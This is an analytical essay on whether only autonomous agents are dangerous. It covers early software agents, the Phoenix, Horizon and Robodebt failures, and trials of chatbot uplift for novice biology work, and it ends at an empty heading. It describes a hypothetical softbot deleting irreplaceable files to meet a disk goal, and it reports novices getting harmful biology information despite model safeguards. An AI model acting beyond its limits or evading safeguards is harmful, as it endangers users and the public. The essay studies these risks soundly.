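Herbert did not learn, but the mail agent Maxims, from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab, started with little knowledge and learned by watching its user. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes (1993) compared such a program to a personal assistant and said it could learn by imitating the user, by getting feedback when it did something wrong, and by training on made-up examples from the user. Maxims worked alongside Eudora, a popular email program. According to a 1995 MIT News article, Maxims could prioritize messages based on the sender, among other things.

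Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo outline the method, called memory-based learning. As the user reads mail, the agent records features of each message and what the user did with it. When a new message arrives, the agent compares it with the remembered ones, picks the action that fits the most similar cases, and calculates its confidence. The user sets two thresholds. If the confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action and waits. If it is above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acts without asking. If it is below both, the agent does nothing. The user can also look through what the agent has learned and tell it to forget something.

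To see how the thresholds work, take an invented example with a simplified formula. A chess club's mailing list sends a message with the word "fixtures" in the subject line. The agent scores each remembered message for similarity, with 0.5 for the same sender, 0.3 if both messages went to a list, and 0.2 for a shared subject word. It remembers five messages:

| Remembered message | Similarity | What the user did |
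|---|---|---|
| Chess club, to the list, "fixtures" | 1.0 | Filed it under Chess |
| Chess club, to the list, other subject | 0.8 | Filed it under Chess |
| Chess club, to the list, other subject | 0.8 | Deleted it |
| Another sender, to a list, "fixtures" | 0.5 | Filed it under Chess |
| A friend, to the user alone, other subject | 0 | Replied |

The confidence in an action is the total similarity of the messages that the user treated that way, divided by the total similarity of all the messages:

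confidence in filing = (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 2.3 / 3.1 ≈ 0.74

Suppose the user sets the tell-me threshold at 0.5 and the do-it threshold at 0.9. The agent suggests filing the message under Chess, and the user agrees. The agent remembers this decision as another case, with a similarity of 1.0 to any later message of the same kind. After five such agreements the confidence is 7.3 / 8.1, or just over 0.90, so the agent files the next one by itself. The user has gradually given up control of this one kind of message after seeing the agent get it right several times.

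If the user had usually deleted the club's messages, the agent would have reached a confidence of 0.9 for deletion just as quickly. This is a weakness in the method, because confidence measures how well an action fits the user's habits, not how much harm a mistake would do. Misfiling a message is a nuisance, but deleting one may destroy the only copy of a contract. A careful user would want a much higher threshold for deleting than for filing.

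Maes reported results from two prototypes, one for mail and one for scheduling meetings, and considered the approach feasible. Such tests show whether an agent predicts its user's choices well enough to be useful. They are less informative about harm, because an agent that is right 99 times in 100 can still delete an important message the other time.

Maxims meets the classic criteria better than anything discussed so far. It is autonomous in the strict sense, because its own experience determines what it does. It also takes the initiative. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of slides on Maes's work, contrasts ordinary software, in which the user has to start every task and monitor every event, with a cooperative process in which people and agents both initiate communication. Maes's group was also developing agents that had social ability even in the strict sense, since they asked other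 users' agents what they would do in a given situation and learned over time which ones gave good advice. Maxims also changes its own later input, because the user responds to each action or suggestion and the agent remembers the response.

### BargainFinder and ShopBot

Shopping agents, also called "shopping bots", searched online stores and listed their prices, so they dealt with strangers' computers instead of their own user's files. By January 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) was presenting them as a remedy for the confusion of shopping on the web.

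BargainFinder, an early shopping agent, compared the prices of music CDs. Its programmers wrote separate instructions for finding the price on each store's pages. This method is reliable until a store changes its pages, and then somebody has to rewrite the instructions.

*A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes ShopBot, a program designed to work out a new store's pages by itself. It started with only the address of the store's home page and some general knowledge about the type of product, and it worked in two phases.

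In the learning phase, ShopBot followed links from a store's home page to find search forms, and discarded those with fields for details such as a name and phone number. It then searched for made-up products, such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", to learn what the store's "not found" page looked like. Next it searched for popular products, and discarded the form if most of those searches failed. Otherwise, it compared the result pages and removed the header and footer they shared.

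The remaining part of the page contained the products, mixed with advertisements and other links. ShopBot reduced each line to its layout, ignoring the words, and scored each layout by adding the number of its lines that contained text, the number that contained a price, and the number that contained a required product detail. For example, if a page had eight product lines with all three and ten menu links with only text, the product layout would score 24 and the menu layout 10. ShopBot would then treat the product layout as the store's format for listing products. Learning took 5 to 15 minutes per store and had to be repeated only if the store redesigned its site.

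In the shopping phase, a user named a product, and ShopBot filled in every store's search form at the same time, extracted the matching lines, and listed the results from cheapest to most expensive.

Doorenbos and colleagues tested ShopBot on seven people who had used a web browser but were new to online shopping. Each had to find the best price for four software products. Three used ShopBot, two had a browser's search tools and a list of 12 stores that ShopBot used, and two had only the search tools. The table gives the averages.

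| Group | Time (min:sec) | Netscape Navigator | eXceed | Microsoft Word | Quicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot | 13:20 | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Search tools and store list | 112:30 | $38.21 | Not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
| Search tools only | 58:30 | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

The averages are rough because each group had only two or three people, but the gap in time is very large. The store list seems to have made people slower, which the researchers attributed to the tedium of repeatedly checking the same shops. One person with the store list found a cheaper copy of Quicken than ShopBot did, at a store ShopBot didn't cover.

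They also asked someone unfamiliar with ShopBot to find software stores with a search form. ShopBot could shop at all ten stores that person found, though it needed help finding the form at one, and the researchers had already studied four of them while designing the program. After one day's work on describing music CDs, ShopBot could shop at four CD stores, compared with three for BargainFinder.

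ShopBot could not distinguish an upgrade from the full product, so the cheaper upgrades rose to the top of its list. The researchers also planned to give it rough price expectations, since a $1.00 price for the Encarta encyclopedia was probably an error rather than a bargain. Because ShopBot only listed prices, these errors wasted a few seconds of the user's time.

Neither shopping program fits the criteria as well as Maxims. In the table below, the boundary around Herbert includes the robot and its onboard computers. For Maxims it includes the program and its memory of past messages, but not Eudora or the user, and for the shopping agents it includes the software but not the stores.

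| Property | Herbert | Maxims | BargainFinder | ShopBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Liberal reading only | Both readings | Liberal reading only | Both readings |
| Social ability | Liberal reading only, at a stretch | Both readings, if it consults other agents | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Reactivity | Both readings | Both readings | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
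| Pro-activeness | Both readings, judging by its behaviour | Both readings | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Running over time | Both readings | Both readings, while the user has mail open | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Own agenda | Liberal reading, strict reading disputable | Both readings | Liberal reading only | Both readings |
| Effect on later input | Both readings | Both readings | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |

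ShopBot meets the strict version of autonomy because it learns each store's format from its own searches, and the strict version of agenda because it tries several search forms and keeps the best. Otherwise it waits for a user, answers and stops. The price list it returns does not normally change the prices it reads next time, but a shopping agent can affect its later input indirectly, as the makers of BargainFinder discovered.

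### Stores that blocked the agents

When Doorenbos and colleagues tried BargainFinder, it attempted to shop at eight stores, and three of them blocked it. The stores had an obvious commercial reason, because a list sorted by price leaves out everything else a shop uses to attract customers. Some companies denied that there was a conflict. In a column by the technology writer Tweney, Joe Kraus, a co-founder of the web portal Excite, said comparison shopping would not make merchants nervous. He argued that his service gave them a place to display their goods and that customers also cared about things like delivery and service contracts.

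Stores could also object to the load on their computers, since a program can request pages far faster than a person. To limit this load, ShopBot's designers capped the number of pages it could fetch while learning a new store.

Both objections came up in eBay v. Bidder's Edge, which a federal court in California decided in May 2000. Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search many online auctions at once, and most of the items in its database came from eBay. To keep the listings current, its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay allowed this for a trial period, but the two companies could not agree on licence terms. eBay then blocked 169 internet addresses it believed Bidder's Edge was using, and Bidder's Edge got around the block by sending its requests through other computers.

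The harm was small. By eBay's figures, Bidder's Edge accounted for at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received and 1.10% of the data it sent out during certain periods in late 1999. eBay claimed no physical damage to its computers and presented no evidence of lost customers or revenue. The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy the auction database without eBay's permission. He treated the visits as a trespass on eBay's property and reasoned that if he allowed them, other companies would do the same, until eBay's customers might no longer be able to use the site. Twenty companies visiting at the same rate would have made nearly a quarter of all requests, which supports his concern.

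Three years later, in Intel v. Hamidi, the California Supreme Court took a narrower view of this kind of trespass, requiring that the unwanted messages damage a computer system or interfere with how it works. Under that standard, the case against Bidder's Edge would have been harder to win.

The Bidder's Edge dispute shows that people at the time feared shopping agents would slow websites and reduce profit margins. The harm came from the number of requests, and a simple script sending as many would have had the same effect. Bidder's Edge's employees decided to get around the block, so the software was not acting against its operators' wishes.

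### The First Law of Robotics

Two of ShopBot's three designers, Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni, had already warned in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

Their concern was side effects. Suppose a user tells a "softbot", a software robot that operates a computer by issuing commands, to bring disk usage below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that had no backup. The program did exactly what the user asked, but the user had not said to keep those files because a human assistant would not have needed to be told.

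Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint that a program should check before it carries out a plan. They called the first "dont-disturb". It names a condition C, and requires that whatever satisfies C before the plan starts still satisfies it after every step:

if C(x) is true at the start, then C(x) is true after step 1, step 2, … and step n, for every x

For the disk example, C(x) could be "file x is on the disk or on a backup tape". A plan that deletes an important file before backing it up breaks the constraint. A plan that copies the file to tape and then deletes it passes, because the file is always on the disk or the tape. The constraint does not cover files that were already missing when the plan started. The second kind of constraint, "restore", is weaker because it lets the program break the condition temporarily as long as the condition holds again at the end. For example,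 a person may unlock a cabinet to fetch a document but should lock it afterwards.

This approach requires somebody to think of the condition first. The planning method also assumed that the program had complete information about the computer and that nothing else was changing it. Neither assumption is true of the web. Weld and Etzioni left open questions such as how to define harm in general and when an agent should stop a person from harming themselves.

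Weld and Etzioni's paper came out a year before the weak notion of agency, when many researchers were trying to define agents, but it addresses a different question. A dont-disturb constraint concerns only what happens to the files, not autonomy, social ability or an agenda. It would be just as useful for a nightly clean-up script that no strict definition counts as an agent. Weld and Etzioni treated safety as something a designer had to add to an agent, so whether a program was an agent did not settle whether it was safe.

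A constraint like this would also fix the weakness in the mail example. If the condition were "message x is in the mailbox or in an archive", a mail agent could not destroy the only copy of a message, even with a confidence of 0.99.

### Why these systems did so little harm

Most of the systems in this section had no constraints of that kind, but they were harmless anyway. To see why, we can look at what each one could change, whether someone could undo the change, and who approved it.

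| System | What it could change | Could someone undo it? | Who approved each act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert | Objects within reach of its arm, in a few offices | Usually, by taking the can back | No one |
| Maxims | One person's mail | Yes for filing, not always for deleting | The user, until confidence passed the do-it threshold |
| BargainFinder and ShopBot | A list on the user's screen, and slightly the load on stores' computers | Yes | The user, who did the buying |

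Human approval cannot fully explain why these systems were harmless, because nobody approved Herbert's actions one by one. Herbert was harmless because its arm could not reach anything important. ShopBot had access to many stores, but it could only read from them, and a person decided what to buy. Maxims could act without approval, but only on one mailbox and only in ways its user had already shown it several times.

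MCAS, which could put an airliner into a dive without anyone's approval and left the pilots little time to reverse it, did badly on all three counts. Yet Maxims meets more of the criteria of agency than MCAS does, especially when they are read strictly. Maxims is a much stronger counterexample than the thermostat to the claim that every agent is dangerous, because no one can reply that it was never really an agent.

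Small changes to these programs would have made them riskier without making them any more like agents. Jango, a commercial product that used University of Washington technology, searched for prices and reviews much as ShopBot did, and could "even initiate an order", according to the university's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997). ShopBot's tendency to list upgrades first was a minor annoyance, but if a program with the same tendency completed orders without asking, people would receive software that didn't work without an earlier version. The program's learning, goal and way of sensing the web would stay the same.

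Franklin and Graesser divided software agents into programs for particular tasks, entertainment programs, and computer viruses. Sumpy, one of the task programs, goes through a computer's files, compresses them, backs them up, and pauses when the computer is busy. A virus spreads to machines without their owners' consent, and removing one copy leaves the others in place. But a simple virus does not learn from experience or cooperate with anyone, so on a strict reading of the weak notion it is not an agent, while Maxims is.

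## Payroll and accounting programs that caused serious harm

Franklin and Graesser gave payroll software as an example of a program that is not an agent, because it stops after each run and its payments do not normally change what it reads next. If the necessity claim (N) is true, every dangerous system meets the criteria of agency, so a program like this should not be dangerous. But a Canadian payroll system has mispaid civil servants for ten years, and prosecutors in the United Kingdom used figures from an accounting system to convict about 1,000 people, many hundreds of them wrongly.

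### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It bought a commercial payroll package, PeopleSoft, hired IBM to help adapt it, and called the result Phoenix. It also moved the pay staff of 46 departments to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where 460 pay advisors were to do the work of 1,200. The government expected these changes to save about $70 million a year. (All sums for Phoenix are in Canadian dollars.)

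According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the payroll program Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules, most of them from over 105 agreements with unions. The ministry in charge added more than 200 custom programs to handle the rules and to exchange data with 34 personnel systems. When an employee's pay changed, their department entered the change in its own personnel system, and a pay advisor entered further details in Phoenix. Phoenix then calculated the pay, the department reviewed and authorised it, and the ministry issued the paycheque.

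Phoenix's designers assumed that people would enter changes as they happened, but departments often entered them late. Suppose a clerk is entitled to higher pay for standing in for her supervisor from 1 March, but her paperwork doesn't reach Phoenix until 20 March. Phoenix has already calculated a paycheque at her old rate, so somebody has to work out the difference. Phoenix should have done this automatically, but its managers had postponed that function until March 2017, and even then 40% of such requests needed some manual work. About one in four outstanding requests concerned this kind of pay.

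Another cause was that Phoenix could not automatically apply the complicated shift rules for nurses, prison officers and coast guard crews. After the launch, the ministry also discovered that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked pay advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. Departments often learned at the last minute when they could review paycheques, and had to do it in the evening or at weekends. Each mistake they missed added another request to the queue.

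The government launched Phoenix in two waves, in February and April 2016. Auditors checked a sample of employees and found that 62% received the wrong pay at least once in the 2016–17 financial year. One paycheque in April 2016 was wrong for 30% of the sample, and one a year later was wrong for 51%. By June 2017 the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees $228 million, about $4,500 each on average, and 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295 million, about $5,000 each. Outstanding pay requests at the departments that used the Miramichi centre had risen from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500.

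The errors have continued. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee in spring 2026 that 29% of the people whose pay her office examined for 2025 had errors, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #28 for Public Accounts*. The ministry's own figure sounds far better. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) gives an average pay accuracy of 98.4% at the end of 2025. The two figures may be compatible, though. If 98.4% is the share of correct paycheques, and each of the 26 paycheques in a year has an independent 1.6% chance of being wrong, then the share of employees with at least one error in the year is

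1 − 0.984²⁶ ≈ 0.34

or about a third. A small error rate per paycheque can therefore affect a large share of employees over a year.

On 25 March 2026 the Miramichi centre still had 206,000 transactions to process, of which 92,000 were more than a year old. The total was 65% lower than at the peak in January 2018. Some employees are still dealing with errors from the first years. CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* describes a Transport Canada employee, Karine Chawla, who learned she still owed $35,000 for overpayments going back to 2017. She said the total included money she had already repaid.

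In November 2017 the government planned to spend $540 million on repairs to the Phoenix payroll system, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned in its *Auditor General's Opening Statement* (2017) that the cost would be much higher. By June 2025 a senior federal official put the cost of fixing Phoenix at $5.1 billion, according to iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025). PIPSC, a union of government professionals, gives a similar figure of nearly $5 billion since 2017 in *Ten years after Phoenix*. When a member of parliament suggested a total of about $5 billion to Hogan, she neither confirmed nor disputed it. At the hoped-for saving of $70 million a year, the government would need about 73 years to recover $5.1 billion.

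The government also has to pay for a replacement, Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary cost estimate of more than $4.2 billion, which excludes important costs of moving all departments to the new system.

### Horizon

The British Post Office relies on postmasters, who run branches under contract. Between about September 1999 and early 2002, it installed an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, in all its branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and used them to calculate how much money the branch should have. If a postmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall:

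shortfall = money the branch should have according to Horizon − money actually in the branch

An error in Horizon's records could make cash seem to be missing from a branch. Suppose a branch has £20,000 in cash after a £5,000 delivery, but a bug makes Horizon record the delivery twice. Horizon then shows £25,000, and the postmaster seems to have lost £5,000.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that "bugs, errors and defects" in the Horizon accounting system produced losses and gains that were not real. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the system was installed that this could happen. The version that replaced it in 2010 had the same kind of problem. Postmasters complained almost from the start, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams concluded that a number of Post Office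 employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known otherwise.

The Post Office held postmasters liable under their contracts for the missing money, and suspended thousands of them. Between 2000 and autumn 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters and branch workers itself in England and Wales, while public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Prosecutors used Horizon's data as evidence that money had gone missing and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted.

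Even someone who had taken nothing could have a reason to plead guilty to false accounting. A conviction for stealing from a post office would probably mean immediate imprisonment, but a person who admitted false accounting could usually expect a suspended or community sentence. Williams had little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to enter this plea.

Some people went to prison, and others lost their businesses or went bankrupt. Neighbours shunned many of them, including some whom the courts had acquitted. The families of 13 people who killed themselves attribute the deaths to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of these deaths, but he considered the link a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

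In 2019 a group of about 555 claimants won their main arguments against the Post Office in the High Court. The inquiry has so far published one of its six volumes, on the human impact and compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote on 8 July that the other five were still some months away. They will cover Horizon's whole history, including the evidence about who knew of the defects. Williams must by law warn people and institutions before he criticises them, and he had sent those warnings for the second and third volumes.

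Compensation has moved faster. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that by 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received £1,731 million, an average of about £124,000 each. The government also announced an independent investigation of the software that came before Horizon. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that some branches used a program called Capture between 1992 and 2000, and that in 2024 the consultancy Kroll found it was probably faulty too.

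### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, did harm with a much simpler calculation. Australia pays many benefits every fortnight and reduces them if the recipient earns money in that fortnight. To look for overpayments, the government took a person's annual income from tax records and, if the person didn't supply payslips, could divide it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. This is accurate only for someone whose earnings are steady. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She is unemployed for the other 13 fortnights, when she claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. The calculation assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that takes away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100, that income would reduce her benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 in each fortnight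 she claimed. The government would demand 13 × 450 = A$5,850 from her, though she owes nothing. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement for the victims in 2021, put the unlawful claims at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people.

### Why neither Phoenix nor Horizon is an agent

In the table below, the boundary around Phoenix includes the payroll package and its custom programs, but not the pay advisors or the departments. The boundary around Horizon includes the software and its records, but not the postmasters, the Post Office's investigators or the courts.

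| Property | Phoenix | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Neither reading | Neither reading |
| Social ability | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Reactivity | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Pro-activeness | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Running over time | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Own agenda | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
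| Effect on later input | Liberal reading only, through people's complaints | Liberal reading only, through people's corrections |

The liberal scores mean little, since almost any program exchanges data, responds to input and has a purpose. Neither system takes any initiative. Both fail even the liberal test for autonomy, because Phoenix needed pay advisors to enter changes and departments to authorise pay, and Horizon needed someone at the counter to enter each transaction. The weak notion requires all four properties, so it excludes both programs on either reading. The Franklin-Graesser definition also excludes them, because both depend on people to supply their input and use their output.

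Phoenix's mistakes affected its later input through people outside the boundary, because an underpaid employee would file a request and an advisor would type it in. A defender of N could cite this loop as evidence that Phoenix was an agent, but that agent would have to include the employees, the advisors and their departments, which make up a large part of the Canadian civil service. By the same reasoning, any program whose users report mistakes would be part of an agent, which would make N true but useless.

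Robodebt is weaker evidence against N. The averaging formula is not an agent, since it is a single division that other software has to call. But the government had also automated much of the work around the formula and removed checks that staff used to make before claiming a debt. If we include that software, the scheme meets the weak notion of agency on a liberal reading, much like the library script that sends overdue notices, so it is a dangerous non-agent only on a strict reading.

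### Did the institutions do the harm?

Someone could accept these scores and still deny that the programs were dangerous. A wrong number in an account hurts nobody until an official acts on it, so perhaps the danger came from the Post Office and the Canadian government instead of their software.

In an apology published by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. Williams blamed the Post Office, Fujitsu and individuals at both for "wholly unacceptable behaviour". If the Post Office had believed its postmasters, the same bugs might have led to little more than tedious corrections.

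Phoenix's managers also made a series of bad decisions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) calls the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and launch, but the approved budget was $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, Phoenix executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions. They also cancelled a planned trial in one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch. Auditors later reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that pay advisors needed and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed testing and nobody had retested them.

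Public Services and Procurement Canada still attributes most of the remaining errors to people, and says that late entry or processing causes about 70% of overpayments.

The objection is right about blame, but N is a claim about which systems are dangerous, and so about which ones deserve scrutiny. An organisation's excessive trust in its software helps make that software dangerous. An inspector who examined Horizon in 1999 could have learned of defects that some Fujitsu employees already knew about, but one who asked only whether Horizon was an agent would have answered no and looked no further. The trial of Phoenix could likewise have shown that it was not ready. In both cases, examining the software could have prevented harm even though people were at fault.

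The objection also applies to agents, because most of them depend on decisions by officials and managers. Boeing decided that MCAS would rely on one sensor, and regulators certified the aircraft. Employees of Bidder's Edge decided to get around eBay's block. If human decisions like these were enough to show that a system was not dangerous, MCAS would not be dangerous, and very few agents would be.

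A more careful defender of N might point out that MCAS moved the aircraft's stabilizer itself, whereas Horizon could not send anyone to prison. Prosecutors, lawyers and judges all had a chance to stop a case. Such checks should make a system less dangerous, but how much they help depends on whether the people involved can check the output. A ShopBot user could see a product's price and description at the store before buying it. Canadian departments had to authorise paycheques that they sometimes had no chance to review. In the Horizon cases, the evidence that money was missing came from the system whose accuracy the postmasters disputed. Williams thinks the courts probably acquitted only about 7.5% of the defendants.

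## One-shot models that give hazardous help

Horizon did harm because officials believed its incorrect figures. A one-shot model, which returns one output for one input and then stops, could instead do harm by giving a correct answer to someone who intends that harm. If such a model is dangerous, it is another counterexample to the necessity claim (N).

### What happens between input and output

The simplest one-shot models return a single number or label. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of a model that predicts from a compound's chemical structure whether it will be a useful drug. Doctors then run the trials and decide whether to give it to patients.

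A language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model's software splits the question into tokens, and the model uses billions of numbers set during training to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "Water freezes at zero degrees", for example, it might give "Celsius" a probability of 0.9 and divide the other 0.1 among thousands of alternatives. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The numbers inside the model don't change, so nothing carries over to the next question.

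A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the software around the model stores the conversation and sends all of it to the model with each new message. A conversation with ten questions is therefore at least ten separate calls to the model, each with a longer input than the one before.

The table scores a one-shot language model on the same seven properties as the earlier systems. The system being scored includes the model and the software that runs a single call, but not the training process, the chat software or the user.

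| Property | One-shot model |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Neither reading, if a call counts as one step |
| Social ability | Liberal reading only |
| Reactivity | Liberal reading only |
| Pro-activeness | Liberal reading only |
| Running over time | Liberal reading only, through repeated calls |
| Own agenda | Liberal reading only |
| Effect on later input | Liberal reading only, through the user's next question |

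A person starts every call, so the model fails even the liberal test of autonomy, as Horizon did. If we instead count each token as a step, the model meets the whole weak notion on a liberal reading, as does the library script that sends overdue notices. On a strict reading, the model fails the weak notion however we count, mainly because it lacks pro-activeness. It never starts a task, and it doesn't check whether its advice worked. If a user following a recipe makes a mistake at the third step, the model gets no information about it unless the user reports it.

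The Franklin-Graesser definition excludes the model because it doesn't act over time. Its words become part of its input while it writes, but they stay inside the software until the answer is finished, so they don't affect any environment it senses. A person then has to read the answer and act on it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have studied hazardous help most closely in biology, where they fear that a chatbot could guide an untrained person towards a biological weapon. They call the difference a model makes "uplift". One way to measure it is to divide the success rate of people with the model by that of people with only the internet. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference.

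*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, filters that normally stop some dangerous requests.

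Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

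Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success, which was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table shows the results for this measure and for the task on which the groups differed most clearly.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
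| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the language models if they made no difference. On the main measure, the trial gave no sign that they helped. The last row looks stronger, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, so its two groups are no longer quite the ones the researchers assigned at random.

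So few people finished the central tasks that Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. They pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with a small handicap or with more than twice the success rate. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, although it was no more likely to reach the end.

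The researchers planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project, so the trial is a poor guide to whether a novice could do the whole job alone. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

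The definition of danger as probability times severity shows why a result like this can't settle the question. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success using only the internet:

expected deaths = 100 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 a year

If access to a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, it would add 4,200 expected deaths a year. It would add 16,200 at the top of the interval (2.62) and prevent 2,600 at the bottom (0.74). The inputs are invented, and the trial measured single laboratory tasks, not attacks. But an effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could still matter a great deal if the harm were large enough.

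### Evidence since the trial

Studies of work on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful purposes, despite the models' safeguards.

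The two studies don't contradict each other, because success in a laboratory takes more than correct answers. Many people have concluded that it also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Two groups of biosecurity researchers doubt that this is much protection. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the conversations from the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. They also found that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice contributed to the novices' failure, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. Only another trial with newer models could measure whether better advice improves laboratory work.

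*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. One of the trial's results supports this argument. More than half of the novices without language models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

Controlled tests with people have been rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI developers, lists only one, by Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This kind of test measures how good a plan looks to a grader,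 so it is closer to Zhang's study than to a test of laboratory work.

Reports of real misuse are also hard to interpret. Police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others were said to have used chatbots and AI search tools to find information about the deadly toxin ricin. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, it is unclear whether the answers helped them. The same article describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so even a clear record of someone's questions may not show their intent.

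Those cases involved trained scientists, and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI amplifies expertise people already have. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Singaporean summary of reporting by Australia's ABC, experts likewise say that AI does not yet let ordinary people make biological weapons easily, and that the work still takes some skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. Novices may therefore be the wrong group to study if the main danger is that a model speeds up a capable laboratory's work.

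### What the developers conclude

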